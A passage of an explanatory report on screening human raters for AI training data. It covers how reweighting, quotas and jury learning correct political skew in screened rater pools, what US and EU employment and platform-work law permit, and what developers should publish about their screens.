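Quotas and weights work only if the conservatives who passed the screen judge as those who failed would have. If the two groups judge differently, no calculation using only the admitted raters' judgments can correct for the difference.

In the earlier example, 80% of right-wing applicants and 20% of left-wing applicants favour an answer. Suppose that among those who passed the screening, only 70% of the right-wing applicants favour it, while the left-wing figure is still 20%.

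| Pool | Calculation | Support for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random | (.50 × .80) + (.50 × .20) | 50% |
| Screened, no correction | (.35 × .70) + (.65 × .20) | 37.5% |
| Screened, reweighted | (.50 × .70) + (.50 × .20) | 45% |

Reweighting removes 7.5 of the 12.5 points of error. A quota that produced the same mix of left and right would do no better. The remaining 5 points come from people missing from the pool, and raising the weights of the people in it would only replace that error with another.

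The research on moral identity and torture gives some reason to expect this kind of difference between conservatives who pass the screening and those who don't.

The only remedy is to keep some randomly chosen raters and compare them with the screened raters on the same political side. With 200 right-wing raters in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about ±8 percentage points, so the developer could only just detect the gap in this example. If it finds a gap on an important subject, it should use the random raters for that subject.

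### Set the mix openly with jury learning

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) offered developers a way to choose the mix of raters openly. They trained a model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. The model learned to predict how each person in the pool would rate a new comment.

The developer then chooses the makeup of an imaginary jury, for example six conservatives and six liberals. For each new comment, the system draws many juries with that makeup, predicts every juror's rating and reports the median jury's verdict. It can also show how many of the juries would disagree with that verdict, and the smallest change in makeup that would reverse it.

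Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset would have supplied by default, and the change altered 14% of the system's classifications. The mix of jurors therefore matters for toxicity ratings, but we can't tell from this study whether the new classifications were better, because there was no agreed answer to compare them with.

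The model's predictions were useful but rough. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions of an individual's rating were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one rating for everybody.

Like a quota, jury learning leaves out the views of conservatives who failed the screen, because it models each conservative juror on one who passed. It also needs far more raters than most screens leave. Gordon and colleagues block any group with too few members to fill its seats repeatedly, and in a pool of 40 that rule would probably exclude both ends of the political range.

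Later work has raised doubts about the groups. Davani and colleagues recount that Orlikowski and colleagues extended this kind of model from individuals to social groups in 2023, but argued against modelling raters by group. A developer could use Davani and colleagues' data to fill seats by moral outlook instead of party, but most of the moral groups in those data showed no clear agreement of their own. A seat reserved for "people who value loyalty" may therefore not represent any shared opinion about the comments.

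Simulated juries are also easy to rerun, so a developer could try different mixes of jurors until it liked the verdicts. It can rule out that suspicion by publishing the mix before it runs the model. Gordon and colleagues suggest letting the affected community help choose the jurors, which would give the mix a better claim to legitimacy than a developer's private choice.

### What American law allows

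The U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2* bans employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added this rule in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. For jobs that federal employment law covers, a developer therefore can't use a lower cut-off for secular applicants after a fairness screen, or for men after an Honesty-Humility screen that favours women.

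Political affiliation is not on the list, so the federal rule doesn't forbid separate cut-offs for left-wing and right-wing applicants. The rule also doesn't mention weighting the ratings of raters already hired, though a developer that paid or promoted raters differently by religion would break other parts of the same law.

The law makes an exception where religion is a "bona fide occupational qualification" that is reasonably necessary to the business. A developer might invoke it to hire Muslims to judge advice about Islamic funerals, but would find it much harder to invoke for a pool that rates answers on every subject.

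A single cut-off can cause legal trouble too. If a screen passed the top tenth of applicants on fairness, and 64% of those who passed came from the more religious half of applicants, about 12.8% of that half would pass, against 7.2% of the other half. Someone who showed such an effect on a religious group could challenge the test, and the developer would have to prove that it was related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the developer could lose if it refused to adopt an acceptable alternative, which might include honesty checks inside the tasks. Developers therefore have a legal as well as a scientific reason to collect evidence that scores predict careful rating.

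Many raters are contractors, and this body of law doesn't protect independent contractors, according to a page archived in 2013 from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces it. But calling someone a contractor doesn't make them one. Under the EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance* (1997), the most important factor is who has the right to control how the person does the work. A rater who picks tasks from a website, chooses when to work, uses their own computer and is paid per task looks like a contractor. A rater with set hours, hourly pay and a supervisor at a data company looks like an employee, possibly of both the data company and the developer that gives the instructions.

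Federal law doesn't cover foreign citizens who work abroad, so raters in Nairobi or Manila depend on local rules.

Some places in the United States do protect political affiliation. The D.C. Code's *§ 2–1402.11. Prohibitions* forbids employers in Washington to refuse someone a job even partly because of political affiliation, and the Code's definition of an employee covers most people who seek work as independent contractors. A political quota that federal law permits could be illegal there. California's *Labor Code section 1101* forbids employers to adopt rules that control employees' political activities or affiliations. It is less clear that a hiring quota does this, but a developer should ask a lawyer before adopting one.

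### What European law allows

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) bars online labour platforms that organise work in the EU, wherever they are based, from using automated systems to infer political opinions or religious beliefs from workers' data. The ban applies from recruitment onward and covers the self-employed. Governments have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to its entry on EU Monitor.

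A platform would break this rule if it guessed applicants' politics from their personality scores and used the guesses to balance a pool. Asking people directly is not inference, but the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, restricts the use of data on religion and political opinion. The directive also bans automated processing of data on a worker's "emotional or psychological state". An automatically scored Honesty-Humility questionnaire may be allowed, because it measures a lasting trait rather than a state, but the wording is ambiguous.

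Before selection begins, platforms must also tell applicants about any automated system they use to select people. This includes the kinds of data the system considers, its main parameters and each parameter's weight.

A developer can measure the skew in its screening with data that is much less sensitive. It can send each applicant an anonymous political and religious survey through a link that records only a score band, such as "top tenth" or "bottom tenth". The answers show how outlook changes with the score, and nobody at the company can look up one person's religion. The developer can't then use quotas or individual weights, because it would need to know who holds which view. This method is still a good choice for a developer that rejects only the lowest scorers.

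### What to publish

Outsiders can't judge a screen from the statement that a company chose honest raters. They need enough detail to repeat the calculation:

- The scales, with the version, the items and the scoring rule, and what the developer wanted the screen to achieve.
- The cut-offs, with the number of people who applied and passed in each country.
- The correlations among all applicants between the score and political orientation, SDO, RWA, religiosity and the moral foundations, with margins of error and the share who declined to answer.
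- The pool's composition before and after the screen, including the ends of the political range and any quotas, weights or jury seats.
- The results on contested items, for the screened pool and a random one, before and after any correction.

The developer should merge very small groups when reporting the makeup of the rater pool, so that nobody can identify the only devout Hindu among 40 raters.

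Publishing the targets next to the results lets people who use the data find shortfalls and allow for them. Davani and colleagues aimed for at least 15% of raters aged 50 or over in every region, but their participant table shows 53 of 530 (10%) in sub-Saharan Africa and 71 of 549 (13%) in Latin America.

Where privacy law permits, the developer should also release the ratings with a code number for each rater and broad categories for the rater's political and religious outlook. Researchers who disagree with the developer's weights could then apply their own and see which verdicts change.
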